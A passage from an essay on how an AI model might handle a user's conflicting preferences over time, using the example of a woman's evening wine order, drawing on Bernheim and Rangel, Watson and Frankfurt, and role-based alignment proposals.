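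Asking her is probably the best course when there is time, since she knows things about her life that no assistant does. But she may answer one way at breakfast and another at six. The assistant could ask her which answer should count. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this is only one more choice, made in its own circumstances, and that a person's choices about her choices can also conflict. If she decides at breakfast that her breakfast decisions should win, she has no reason to accept that at six. Their argument resembles Watson's objection to Frankfurt.

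The regress matters less in practice than in theory, because the assistant can agree on a procedure with her without proof that her calm self has final authority. It might suggest that any change to her instructions take effect the next day, as it did with the phone limits. Her evening self could still cancel the arrangement, but would have to do so a day ahead. The delay favours patience over impulse, and a contented drinker would find it a nuisance, so the assistant should offer it and not impose it.

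The assistant also has to decide what to do while it waits for an answer. If a wine order is due at six, placing it and holding it back both affect her evening. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the standards for AI systems should depend on their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate them. On this approach, the right action depends on the kind of help she has asked for, even when the evidence about her is the same. An assistant she uses for groceries should probably place the order, as a shop would, while one she took on to help her drink less should probably hold it and remind her why.

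An AI's role won't always settle which signal it should follow, because a general-purpose assistant may handle someone's grocery shopping and coach them at the same time. People with addictions would also need a real say in the negotiations. In the dispute over lost pleasure, officials, economists and campaigners did most of the arguing about what smoking was worth to smokers.
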